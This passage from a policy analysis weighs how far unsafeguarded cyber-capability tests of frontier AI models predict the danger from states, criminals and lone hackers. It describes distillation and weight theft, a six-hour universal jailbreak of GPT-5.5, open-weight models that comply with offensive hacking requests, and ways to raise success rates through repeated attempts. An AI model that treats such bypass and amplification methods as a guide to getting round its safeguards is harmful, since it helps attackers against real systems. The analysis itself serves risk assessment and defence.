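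A state can also improve a domestic model through distillation, in which a company sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can transfer skill in programming and reasoning at a fraction of the cost of developing it independently. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attack methods, although its experts were very uncertain about how well the AI-specific methods would work.

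Distillation trains a new model on whatever answers its makers can collect from a stronger one, without copying the stronger model's weights. If the stronger model refuses to write exploits, those answers will contain few of them. Its general programming skill would still help, because finding flaws requires a good understanding of code, and a state could supply the missing attack techniques from its own files. The new model might be good at hacking, but testing the original model would not show how good.

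In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with it. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

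In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers do often distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the practice is not in itself illegal. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

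The accusations concern companies that want better commercial products, and they do not show that any Chinese agency has used distillation to build a hacking model. But the Chinese government could benefit without running its own distillation campaign. It could use the companies' published weights like anyone else, or ask the companies for unreleased versions.

Stolen know-how could also help a state build its own model. A developer can keep weights in a few protected places, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff. RAND's later report on algorithmic insights concludes that this makes the methods far harder to contain than weights. An employee who changes jobs may take an important training method with them without copying a file. The state would still need chips, data and skilled researchers to use what it stole, so this route favours countries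 that already have a strong AI industry.

### Lawful access by the developer's own government

The US government can obtain a model very close to the tested variant without breaking in, because it can ask developers for early access. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The administration briefed selected companies on the framework in August, but it was still unclear who would review the models or have access to them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said it would work with government agencies to test Astra.

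Permission to test a model does not necessarily include permission to use it in attacks. A testing agency may use a version without safeguards on the developer's servers, where the developer can record and stop the work. A military or intelligence agency that wanted to use the same model in operations would need a separate agreement, and would probably want its own copy so that the developer could not see its targets.

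The US government can also influence which other governments get access. The earlier Axios article on Mythos cites a report that the White House had urged Anthropic not to make the model more widely available, for national security reasons. Meanwhile, OpenAI was helping US agencies and allied governments join its programme for versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with fewer cyber restrictions. An ally on good terms with Washington can therefore get a trusted-access version, and sometimes an evaluator's version, without spying.

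### Which states can use each route?

Lawful access is the obvious choice for the United States. Britain and other close allies can also use it, although they depend on American companies and, increasingly, on American officials.

China has more ways to obtain an unrestricted frontier model than any other rival state. Its intelligence services can try to steal one or recruit insiders, its AI industry can use stolen weights or methods, and it has strong domestic models if those attempts fail.

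Russia also has intelligence services that could attempt a theft, but its AI industry is weaker, so it would probably gain more from a finished model than from stolen research. North Korea has less computing power, but it has repeatedly placed IT workers in Western companies under false names, and it could use the same method to put someone inside a developer, a contractor or an approved security firm. Most other states can realistically use only ordinary accounts and open-weight models. Both are useful for hacking, but ordinary accounts leave the safeguards in place, and open-weight models are usually weaker.

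Only theft, insider access and lawful supply can give a state something close to the model that testers use. These routes could also give it a better model, because developers hold models they have not released. OpenAI used Astra internally for weeks before releasing it to the public on 3 September 2026, so a thief who stole its weights in August would have had the model before any customer. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that another unreleased OpenAI model had played a key role in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI has since deactivated that model.

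The Cipher Brief opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that such internal models are the real target for America's rivals. This argument has grown stronger since developers began to delay releases on safety grounds. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was holding back its largest planned training run while it improved security. It restarted a large run on 28 August under new security requirements. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that by late November Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The longer a developer holds a model back, the longer someone who stole it could use abilities that no published test has measured.

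## What could a well-resourced state add that testers do not?

A state that holds a model's weights can keep training the model and run it with better software and more computing power. It can also pair the model with expert hackers, supply intelligence about the target and let the work continue for months. Testers do some of this, but rarely on the scale a state could, so a published score may be well below what the state could achieve. There is useful public evidence about extra training and computing power, but very little about the rest.

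### Resources beyond the weights

Training on secret exploits is probably the hardest of these additions for testers to copy. Some intelligence services collect exploits that no software maker has seen. A state could turn each one into an exercise by setting up the vulnerable software on an isolated machine, letting the model attack it thousands of times and rewarding the attempts that work. The model would then practise on undisclosed flaws in real products, whereas most public training material consists of puzzles and published flaws.

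Better agent software would help too. AISI deliberately uses a simple scaffold for its shorter hacking tasks and acknowledges that this reduces success rates. A state could write software that divides an operation among many copies of the model, records what each has tried and connects the copies to the tools the state's hackers already use. It could also pay for much longer runs, and AISI found that recent models benefit most from higher token limits.

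Expert operators could rescue attempts that would otherwise fail. When OpenAI tested Astra on a hardened browser, its experts were allowed to check results but not to offer ideas. A state's operators would be free to point the model to a promising part of the code or stop it from pursuing a dead end.

Intelligence about a target can make the task easier. The models in AISI's Zero Energy test started without login details. A state may already have a stolen password, a network diagram or a list of the software versions in use, and each could remove a step from the attack.

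A state can spend more time on an attack than testers do. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than two days, while an operation at level OC4 on RAND's scale can last a year. In that time, a state could retrain the model after a failure, or wait for the target to install a product that the state knows how to attack.

### OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI simulated part of what a well-resourced state could do with the model. Wallace and colleagues removed its refusals and then trained it to hack, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, which few outsiders could match.

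Removing refusals did not meaningfully improve the model's hacking, because the original model had refused none of the hacking tests. In biology, removing refusals accounted for much of the improvement.

For the second step, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. They gave it a terminal, standard hacking tools and a web browser, and blocked websites that contained solutions. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the hacking-trained version scored 3 percentage points below o3. On five small cyber ranges, every model, including o3, scored zero without hints. The study and the model card conflict on whether hints helped.

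OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three rival open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, but only in biology. In hacking, OpenAI compared it only with o3, so the study does not show whether gpt-oss was better or worse at hacking than its open-weight rivals. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this training had not brought gpt-oss to the High threshold.

The researchers tried several other methods, such as having the model propose several commands at each step and choose the best, or training it on successful attempts by a stronger OpenAI model. None of the methods added more than four percentage points. Most of the failures came from the model's general weaknesses as an agent, such as misjudging time limits, misusing tools or giving up too early. Gpt-oss already had extensive training in such work, so the researchers were not surprised that extra hacking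 practice did little.

This is good evidence that money and skilled engineers could not quickly make gpt-oss much better at hacking. It is weaker evidence about what a state could do, because the training set contained no real-world zero-days. The simulated attacker also had no inside knowledge of a target and no team of hackers working with the model.

The result is also out of date. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Three months of ordinary development made far more difference than specialised training had made to gpt-oss. Specialised training may also be more effective on newer models, because if a model no longer loses track of time or gives up early, a lack of hacking knowledge is more likely to be its main limitation.

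### Is there a 2026 successor?

No 2026 study seems to have repeated both steps on a current open-weight model and published the results. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's specialised cyber models, which start from much stronger general models.

GPT-5.5-Cyber's improvement over GPT-5.5 varied widely by test. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports a rise from 81.8% to 85.6% on CyberGym and from 63.1% to 69.8% on SEC-bench Pro, another test of security skills. The gain on ExploitGym was 13.6 points, about twice the gain on SEC-bench Pro. OpenAI judged that its next specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, had improved on some of the tasks it was trained for, but not enough to reach the Critical threshold.

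These results suggest that specialised training now brings moderate gains, but a state might train for different skills. OpenAI built these models for defenders and security testers, who have less need to stay hidden for months. A state could reward a model for avoiding detection, where Irregular found almost no difference between Sol and Astra.

People other than developers can also do this training. *Feyospace-v1* (Li et al., 2026) describes how a seven-person team trained open-weight models to a leading level in hacking, using 164,269 records of attempts that the team had checked by running them.

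The starting point for such training has also improved. In mid-2026, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two of the strongest open-weight models for hacking at the time. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused to reverse engineer software, but that AISI could get past the refusal by retrying. So, as with gpt-oss, removing refusals would have added little. A state starting from one of these models would have been about four months behind the best closed models before doing any training of its own.

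### How much does a small computing budget add?

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), by a group mostly based at Princeton University, studied an attacker with very little money. The group limited themselves to eight hours of computing on one H100, a high-end AI chip, at a cost of less than $36. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model, on 36 puzzles from a high-school hacking competition. The model solved an average of 58% in a single attempt. With the extra computing, the best method raised this by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%.

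The researchers compared five ways to spend the budget, none of which used a stronger model or human help:

- **More attempts.** The agent tries each puzzle again until it succeeds. The budget allowed up to 33 attempts.
- **Longer attempts.** The agent can issue more commands before it has to stop. This stopped helping at about 40 rounds, and agents often got stuck repeating the same command.
- **Better prompts.** After each failure, the model reads the record of what happened and writes advice for the next attempt. This brought the largest gain.
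- **Self-training.** The researchers trained the model on 33 of its own successful attempts at other puzzles, and it then did better on the test puzzles.
- **Better agent software.** The model redesigns the steps that the agent follows. This also helped, but the results varied a lot from one version to the next.

Differences in scoring partly explain why a far more expensive effort in the gpt-oss study achieved almost nothing. Wei and colleagues compared many attempts with a single attempt. OpenAI already gave gpt-oss credit for a challenge if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded, so its starting score included much of the gain from repeated attempts. Wei and colleagues also used easier puzzles and an older model with more room to improve.

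A state could not expect the same 40% improvement from a frontier model, and a model that already solves every puzzle cannot improve at all. The study is more useful as a guide to how testers should work. If a tester reports the result of one attempt, an attacker with $36 to spend may be able to get a higher score. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend that testers keep increasing the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and publish evidence that it has. This would partly address OpenAI's concern that one round of testing gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities.

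### Repeated attempts

A simple formula shows why the number of attempts matters so much. If one run succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k runs fail. AISI first measured a 3-in-10 success rate for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. At that rate, the chance that ten runs all fail is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the chance of at least one success is about 97%. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed the same range in 7 of 10 attempts. At that rate, three runs would be enough for a 97% chance of at least one success.

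The result is uncertain because ten attempts give only a rough estimate of p. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%. At 7%, ten runs would produce at least one success only about half the time.

The formula also assumes that each run is independent. This is not quite true, even on a private practice network, because every run uses the same model. If the model lacks knowledge that the attack requires, it may fail in the same way every time. Wallace and colleagues allowed for this by changing the formula to 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α). The runs are independent when α is 1, and each extra run adds less as α falls. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on professional-level challenges.

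On a real network, the defenders' reactions also matter. Wei and colleagues distinguish between "non-stateful" targets, which an attacker can reset after each failure, and "stateful" ones, which change in response to an attack. A program file on the attacker's own computer is non-stateful, while a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords is stateful. Defenders who notice a failed attack can also block the attacker's address, change passwords, fix the flaw and watch more closely. Another attempt is then less likely to succeed and may not be possible at all.

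The table shows how much this could matter when a single run has a 30% chance of success. The second column assumes independent runs. The third uses the adjusted formula with α set to 0.5, and the last assumes that defenders detect half of all failed runs and then shut the attacker out permanently. The α value and the detection rate are illustrative, since nobody has measured either for a state attack.

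| Planned runs | Independent runs | Runs with shared blind spots | Defenders stop the attack after half of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 46% | 44% |
| 10 | 97% | 68% | 46% |
| 30 | More than 99% | 86% | 46% |

If defenders react this way, the attacker gains almost nothing from planning more than three runs. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that models able to work alone for longer could make brute-force attacks possible. But Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says*, a summary of the Axios story, includes the comment that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily".

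A state can avoid some of this problem by practising on a copy of its target. It can buy the same firewall, install the same software versions and let the model fail hundreds of times on the copy. It would then attack the real network only once or twice, with a plan that already works on the copy. Wei and colleagues describe a similar method, in which an attacker studies a target, imitates it offline and uses the imitation for training. Good intelligence makes the copy more accurate, so spying and computing power are more useful together than separately.

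Searching for zero-days suits this approach especially well, because the attacker can do nearly all the work on a private copy of the software. Wallace and colleagues think hundreds of attempts may be practical for a well-resourced group searching open-source code, but would probably deter one that wants to avoid detection on a live system. The 97% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to offline searches, apart from the model's blind spots, but a poor guide to covert work on live systems.

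### Solo capability and uplift to experts

States already employ skilled hackers, which is the main argument against using a model's score to measure the danger from a state. The score measures what the model can do alone, not uplift, which is the difference between what the hackers achieve with the model and what they would achieve without it.

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) use this idea to judge individual requests. They estimate how much harm an attack could do and how much an answer would increase the attacker's chance of success, given the expertise the attacker would need without it.

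Suppose a state team would break into a network 80% of the time without a model and 85% of the time with one. The uplift is 5 percentage points, even if the model alone would succeed 70% of the time. Someone who could never break in without help could gain up to 70 points from the same model. A high solo score can therefore greatly overstate how much a model adds to an expert team.

A test can also understate what a well-resourced state could do with a model. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that two models in the series, Sol and Terra, could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but could not complete attacks on hardened targets alone. Both would score zero on a test that rewards only complete attacks, even though an experienced team could use those parts to finish an attack.

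A small uplift can still pose a serious danger. Linder and colleagues argue that a few highly capable groups often account for much of the risk from hacking and that a small fraction of attacks cause most of the harm. If so, a 5-point gain for one of these groups could matter more than a much larger gain for someone who attacks minor targets.

#### Scale and speed

A state team that nearly always succeeds cannot improve its success rate much, but it could still work faster or attack more targets. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. Atkinson is a customer quoted in OpenAI's own announcement, and he compared the model with older models, not with unaided experts. His comment still suggests that specialists can get useful help from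 a current model.

OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to look for flaws in widely used software. It found more than 400 vulnerabilities in the kernel (the core) of one popular operating system that could give an attacker higher privileges. A state needs only a few good flaws to enter one ministry, but with hundreds it could use different ones against different targets, so the discovery of one attack would not expose the others. It could also quickly replace any flaw that the software maker fixed.

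The espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025 suggests the same conclusion. Its operators may have had the skill to attack any one of their roughly thirty targets without the model. The model probably helped mainly by letting a small team attack so many.

#### Studies with skilled people

The most rigorous published uplift study did not include experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial run for AISI with 157 people, from novices to technically skilled participants. Half had access to AI models from 2025. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. On the easiest series of tasks, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants, which fits the idea that skilled people gain less.

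That trial would also understate the uplift from an unrestricted model. Half of the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those participants had to follow up at least three times. A state with a retrained model would not face these refusals.

In a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code with two newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each one in less than an hour, with only minor human help when a process got stuck, although the earlier study had measured little uplift on these challenges. But the follow-up used newer models and a more independent agent, so it does not show how much uplift those models would have given people, least of all experts.

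A large competition run by Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, offers some evidence about stronger participants. It lasted 72 hours and had 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the analysis covered 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision and 958 teams without AI. According to Hack The Box, among teams that attempted at least one challenge, 73.3% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 46% of those without.

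TechIntelPro's *Hack The Box* (2026) reports that AI made elite teams up to 4.1 times faster, compared with 1.4 times across all teams. However, Abdullahi, in *Hack the Box*, reports that teams in the middle of the skill range gained the most from AI. Both could be true if elite teams would have solved most of their challenges without AI and mainly used it to finish sooner. Teams chose whether to use AI rather than being randomly assigned, so those that used it may have differed in other ways, such as programming skill.

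Two other studies involved security professionals but did not measure uplift. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested professionals and AI agents on the same live university network, and found that the study's own agent software, ARTEMIS, compared well with the professionals at a fraction of the cost. It did not test professionals working with agents. Participants had up to 10 hours of active work, while a normal penetration test takes one to two weeks. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved actions they would otherwise have blocked.

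In the other study, AISI's own engineering and security teams spent two weeks using frontier models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of AISI's research platform. They found several real problems, including an unknown cloud setting that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This is closer to how a state might work, with experts directing models at a system they understand well. But no second team did the same work without AI, so nobody can tell how much the models contributed.

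None of these studies tested a team like a state's. Doing so would mean giving experienced hackers with their own private tools a model that does not refuse and months to attack a defended target, then comparing their results with those of a similar team without the model. A government could run this trial with its own hackers but would have good reason to keep the result secret.

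## How far do these results overstate the danger from criminals and lone hackers?

Tests without safeguards overstate what most criminals can do with the newest closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. A criminal using the public version has to get past refusals and classifiers, and may lose the account. But this protection is temporary, because open-weight models have recently reached similar skill about three to seven months after closed ones, and nobody can enforce safeguards on a model whose weights are public.

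### Breaking a closed model's safeguards

In spring 2026, experts at AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards with a universal jailbreak, which is a single technique that works across many requests. It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model works as an agent over many steps. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak took six hours to develop.

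GPT-5.5's original safeguards were clearly breakable. OpenAI then updated them several times, but a configuration problem in the version it deployed kept AISI from checking the final set-up, so AISI could not say how well the updated safeguards worked.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the people who found the jailbreak as expert red-teamers. Most lone hackers would need longer than the six hours they took, and many would never succeed. Invited testers also don't normally have to worry about losing their accounts while they experiment. But once one person finds a jailbreak, they can sell or publish it, and others can use it until the developer blocks it.

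OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards by adding classifiers that monitor GPT-5.6's internal activity and putting more work into refusal training for Astra. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%.

At Astra's rate of 8.5% per try, at least one of ten independent tries would get past the refusals about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10), before counting classifiers and bans. If a classifier then caught nine in ten of those requests (an illustrative figure), the chance would fall to about 8%.

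Real attempts are not independent, since a model that has refused nine versions of the same trick will probably refuse the tenth. Failed attempts can also count against the attacker, because Astra refuses more requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. OpenAI's monitoring of those users covers more context, which should make it harder to split an attack into innocent-looking pieces.

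The refusal rates are averages over OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks. They do not measure how long an expert would need to find a new jailbreak that works on Astra. AISI measured that time for GPT-5.5.

Some slightly older models hardly needed a jailbreak. In the more realistic tests by Jones and colleagues, most models almost never refused to attack sites belonging to government, healthcare, power or transport organisations, although the researchers think a model should always refuse to do so. GPT-5.2 refused most often, at 62%.

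Cyber safeguards also cover only part of what criminals do. Anthropic's cyber classifiers aren't meant to cover fraud, scams or theft from cryptocurrency wallets, although separate classifiers block some of this activity. Hacking tests mostly leave these crimes out too, so a model's hacking score is a poor guide to how much it would help a fraudster.

### Identity checks, bans and cost

Identity checks and bans are much harder to measure than refusals, because developers do not seem to publish how many attackers they block. Most of the public evidence concerns people who evaded these controls. A few Discord users got access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's credentials, and the companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

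Criminals can also buy access from resellers. Martin reports that in November 2026 the NCSC named illegal resellers as one of the reasons AI-assisted attacks had become cheaper. A reseller's customer never has to prove their identity to the developer, and if the developer closes one account, the reseller may be able to supply another. But resellers supply the public product, which still refuses some requests and runs classifiers, while testers use a version without safeguards.

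Cost is a weaker barrier. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168, and open-weight models can be cheaper still. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of the three on The Last Ones, so an attacker who chose it to save money would be using a less capable model.

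### Grading a jailbreak

A jailbreak that gets a model to explain a well-known attack is much less serious than one that gets it to write new exploits for any target. Anthropic has drafted a scale to express the difference, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with help from its Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The grade depends on four factors:

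| Factor | What it measures | How scoring works |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond tools they already have | Highest if the model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences; a zero makes the whole jailbreak CJS-0 |
| Breadth | How many different targets and types of attack it works on | Zero if it works on only one vulnerability |
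| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with AI a person needs to turn the technique into a working attack | Higher if the model does more of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily attackers can obtain the technique | Highest if it is public; zero if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which it can raise but not lower. For example, it might raise the level if a jailbroken model found a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak rarely worked.

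AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would score highly for breadth, since it worked on every request in the test. It would score zero for discoverability as long as AISI and OpenAI kept it secret. Capability gain can't be scored from the press accounts, because they report that the model gave prohibited help but not whether the help was better than what attackers could already get elsewhere.

That comparison can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else would have been serious, but finding it today adds no capability because every vulnerability scanner already detects it. Similarly, a jailbreak of a closed model grows less serious as freely available models become able to do the same work.

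### Does a jailbroken model perform as well?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how well the same model hacks when jailbroken and when its safeguards are off. There are reasons to expect the jailbroken model to do worse. An attacker who hides the purpose of the work may have to leave out information the model needs, and one who splits the work into small requests has to combine the answers.

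Blocked requests to Fable 5 usually go to the weaker Opus 4.8, so an attacker whose jailbreak works only some of the time would get Fable 5's help on some steps and Opus 4.8's on others. The test without safeguards measures Fable 5 on every step.

Unreliable answers are a bigger problem for beginners than for experts. Under Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak scores lower for capability gain if only some of the model's answers work and an expert has to identify which ones. The state-backed group that misused Claude in 2025 had people who could check Claude's false claims, but a novice might not recognise a broken exploit or know how to repair it.

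AISI's jailbreak worked even on tasks with many steps, which suggests that the loss is not always large. But getting a model to attempt a prohibited task is easier than getting it to complete a 32-step attack. Evaluators could measure the loss by running the same cyber range twice, once with the safeguards off and once with testers who have to break through them. Until someone does, the score without safeguards is best treated as an upper estimate of what a jailbreaker could get from the same model with the same tools and budget.

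### Open-weight models as a way round the safeguards

Criminals can avoid most of these barriers by running their own copy of an open-weight model. Only the refusal training remains, and AISI notes that users can often reverse it easily. Criminals may not even need to reverse it. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. AISI and CAISI published this finding four days before the planned deadline for releasing the weights, so they probably had not needed to retrain the model to get it to cooperate.

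The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* put the finding more strongly than the institutes' updated assessment, reporting that the model helped "without pushback". The assessment does not use that phrase or give a refusal rate, so it does not establish that Kimi K3 never objected.

Other tests of Chinese models had similar results:

- GLM-5.2, from the company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.
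- A DeepSeek model complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams, according to the law and policy journal Just Security.
- GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, had safeguards that simple techniques bypassed between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. They found that the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards, but a serious attacker would look for techniques that work against Claude. So their test is better evidence that GLM-5.3 is easy to misuse than that Claude is hard to misuse.

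Kimi K3 was much less capable than the best closed models. It completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. On ExploitBench, it did not run its own code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their system-level safeguards disabled. A criminal would have to use the public versions, and Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts at the same benchmark. Someone without a jailbreak may get more use from a weaker model that allows the work than from a stronger one that blocks it.

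Running the largest open-weight models privately is still difficult for an amateur. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes (Callahan, 2026, *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*), so loading them would take at least 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, renting 20 chips would cost $40 an hour, and an OC1 hobbyist's $1,000 would last about 25 hours.

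Most hobbyists would find it easier to pay a company that already hosts the model. That company could close a suspicious account, but the user could then try another host. Smaller models also catch up eventually. *Open-weight models*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year. That finding was about general ability, so small models may take longer to catch up in hacking.

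A serious attack can already be developed for about $1,000. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on the "patch gap", the time between the publication of a security fix and its delivery to users. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had published fixes that it had not yet shipped. GLM-5.3 used them to identify the flaws and build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits could have exposed a user's files, saved passwords and login cookies if the user loaded a web page prepared by an attacker.

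The model started from published fixes, so its task was easier than finding zero-days. But users who have not received the update face much the same danger. The experiment did not require a closed model, stolen weights or a state's budget.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

If open-weight models keep improving, testing a model without safeguards shows roughly what capabilities criminals may be able to download later. How useful that warning is depends on how long open-weight models take to match the tested model.

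AISI found in July 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI (2026) also judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

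More recent estimates differ. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In December, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models.

| Source | Date | Open-weight model | Estimated lag | Basis |
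|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | Short hacking tasks and cyber ranges |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | Hacking tests |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI's index of hacking ability |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months | General benchmark scores |

Raschka's lower figure is for a newer model and comes from general benchmarks, while Barry measured hacking, so it does not necessarily mean that the gap in hacking has halved since October. An open-weight model can be close to the best closed models in general ability but further behind on long attacks, as GLM-5.2 was on AISI's ranges.

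The answer also depends on which hacking test is used. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, higher than both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed them on ExploitBench. A criminal who only needs to reproduce old flaws, as in CyberGym, on neglected systems might therefore notice little difference between open and closed models, even if someone building attacks on an up-to-date browser would.

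A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in skill. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes an earlier study by Lyptus Research, which measured hacking tasks by how long a human would need to complete them. The length of task that models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models trailed the best closed models by about 5.7 months, so they could handle tasks about half as long.

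Mythos Preview is an example of how quickly a restricted ability can spread. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it expected another AI company to take six to 18 months to release one with similar hacking skill, according to Axios. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within weeks.

GLM-5.3 then came close to Mythos Preview on at least one important skill. It built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), a difference that could easily be chance. Z.ai initially limited the model to selected security partners in controlled environments, but by early September anyone could download the weights. A level of exploit-building skill that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release was therefore freely available about five months later.

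If open-weight models continued to lag by three to seven months, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra's November results on Zero Energy between February and June 2027. This extrapolation does not come from any of these studies. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Developers could also withhold their strongest weights.

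Defenders can use the delay to fix flaws before the same abilities become widely available. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Mythos Preview. Users are protected only once the software's maker fixes a flaw and they install the update, so the useful part of the delay may be much shorter than the whole.

### What attackers have used so far

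Attackers are already using open models, mostly against familiar weaknesses. On 3 November 2026, the head of the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents over the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI was finding software flaws much faster than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them.

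Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The rise does not contradict the above, because the attackers were exploiting old problems, not the newly discovered flaws. The NCSC's examples of weaknesses that AI can now find in minutes include forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs.

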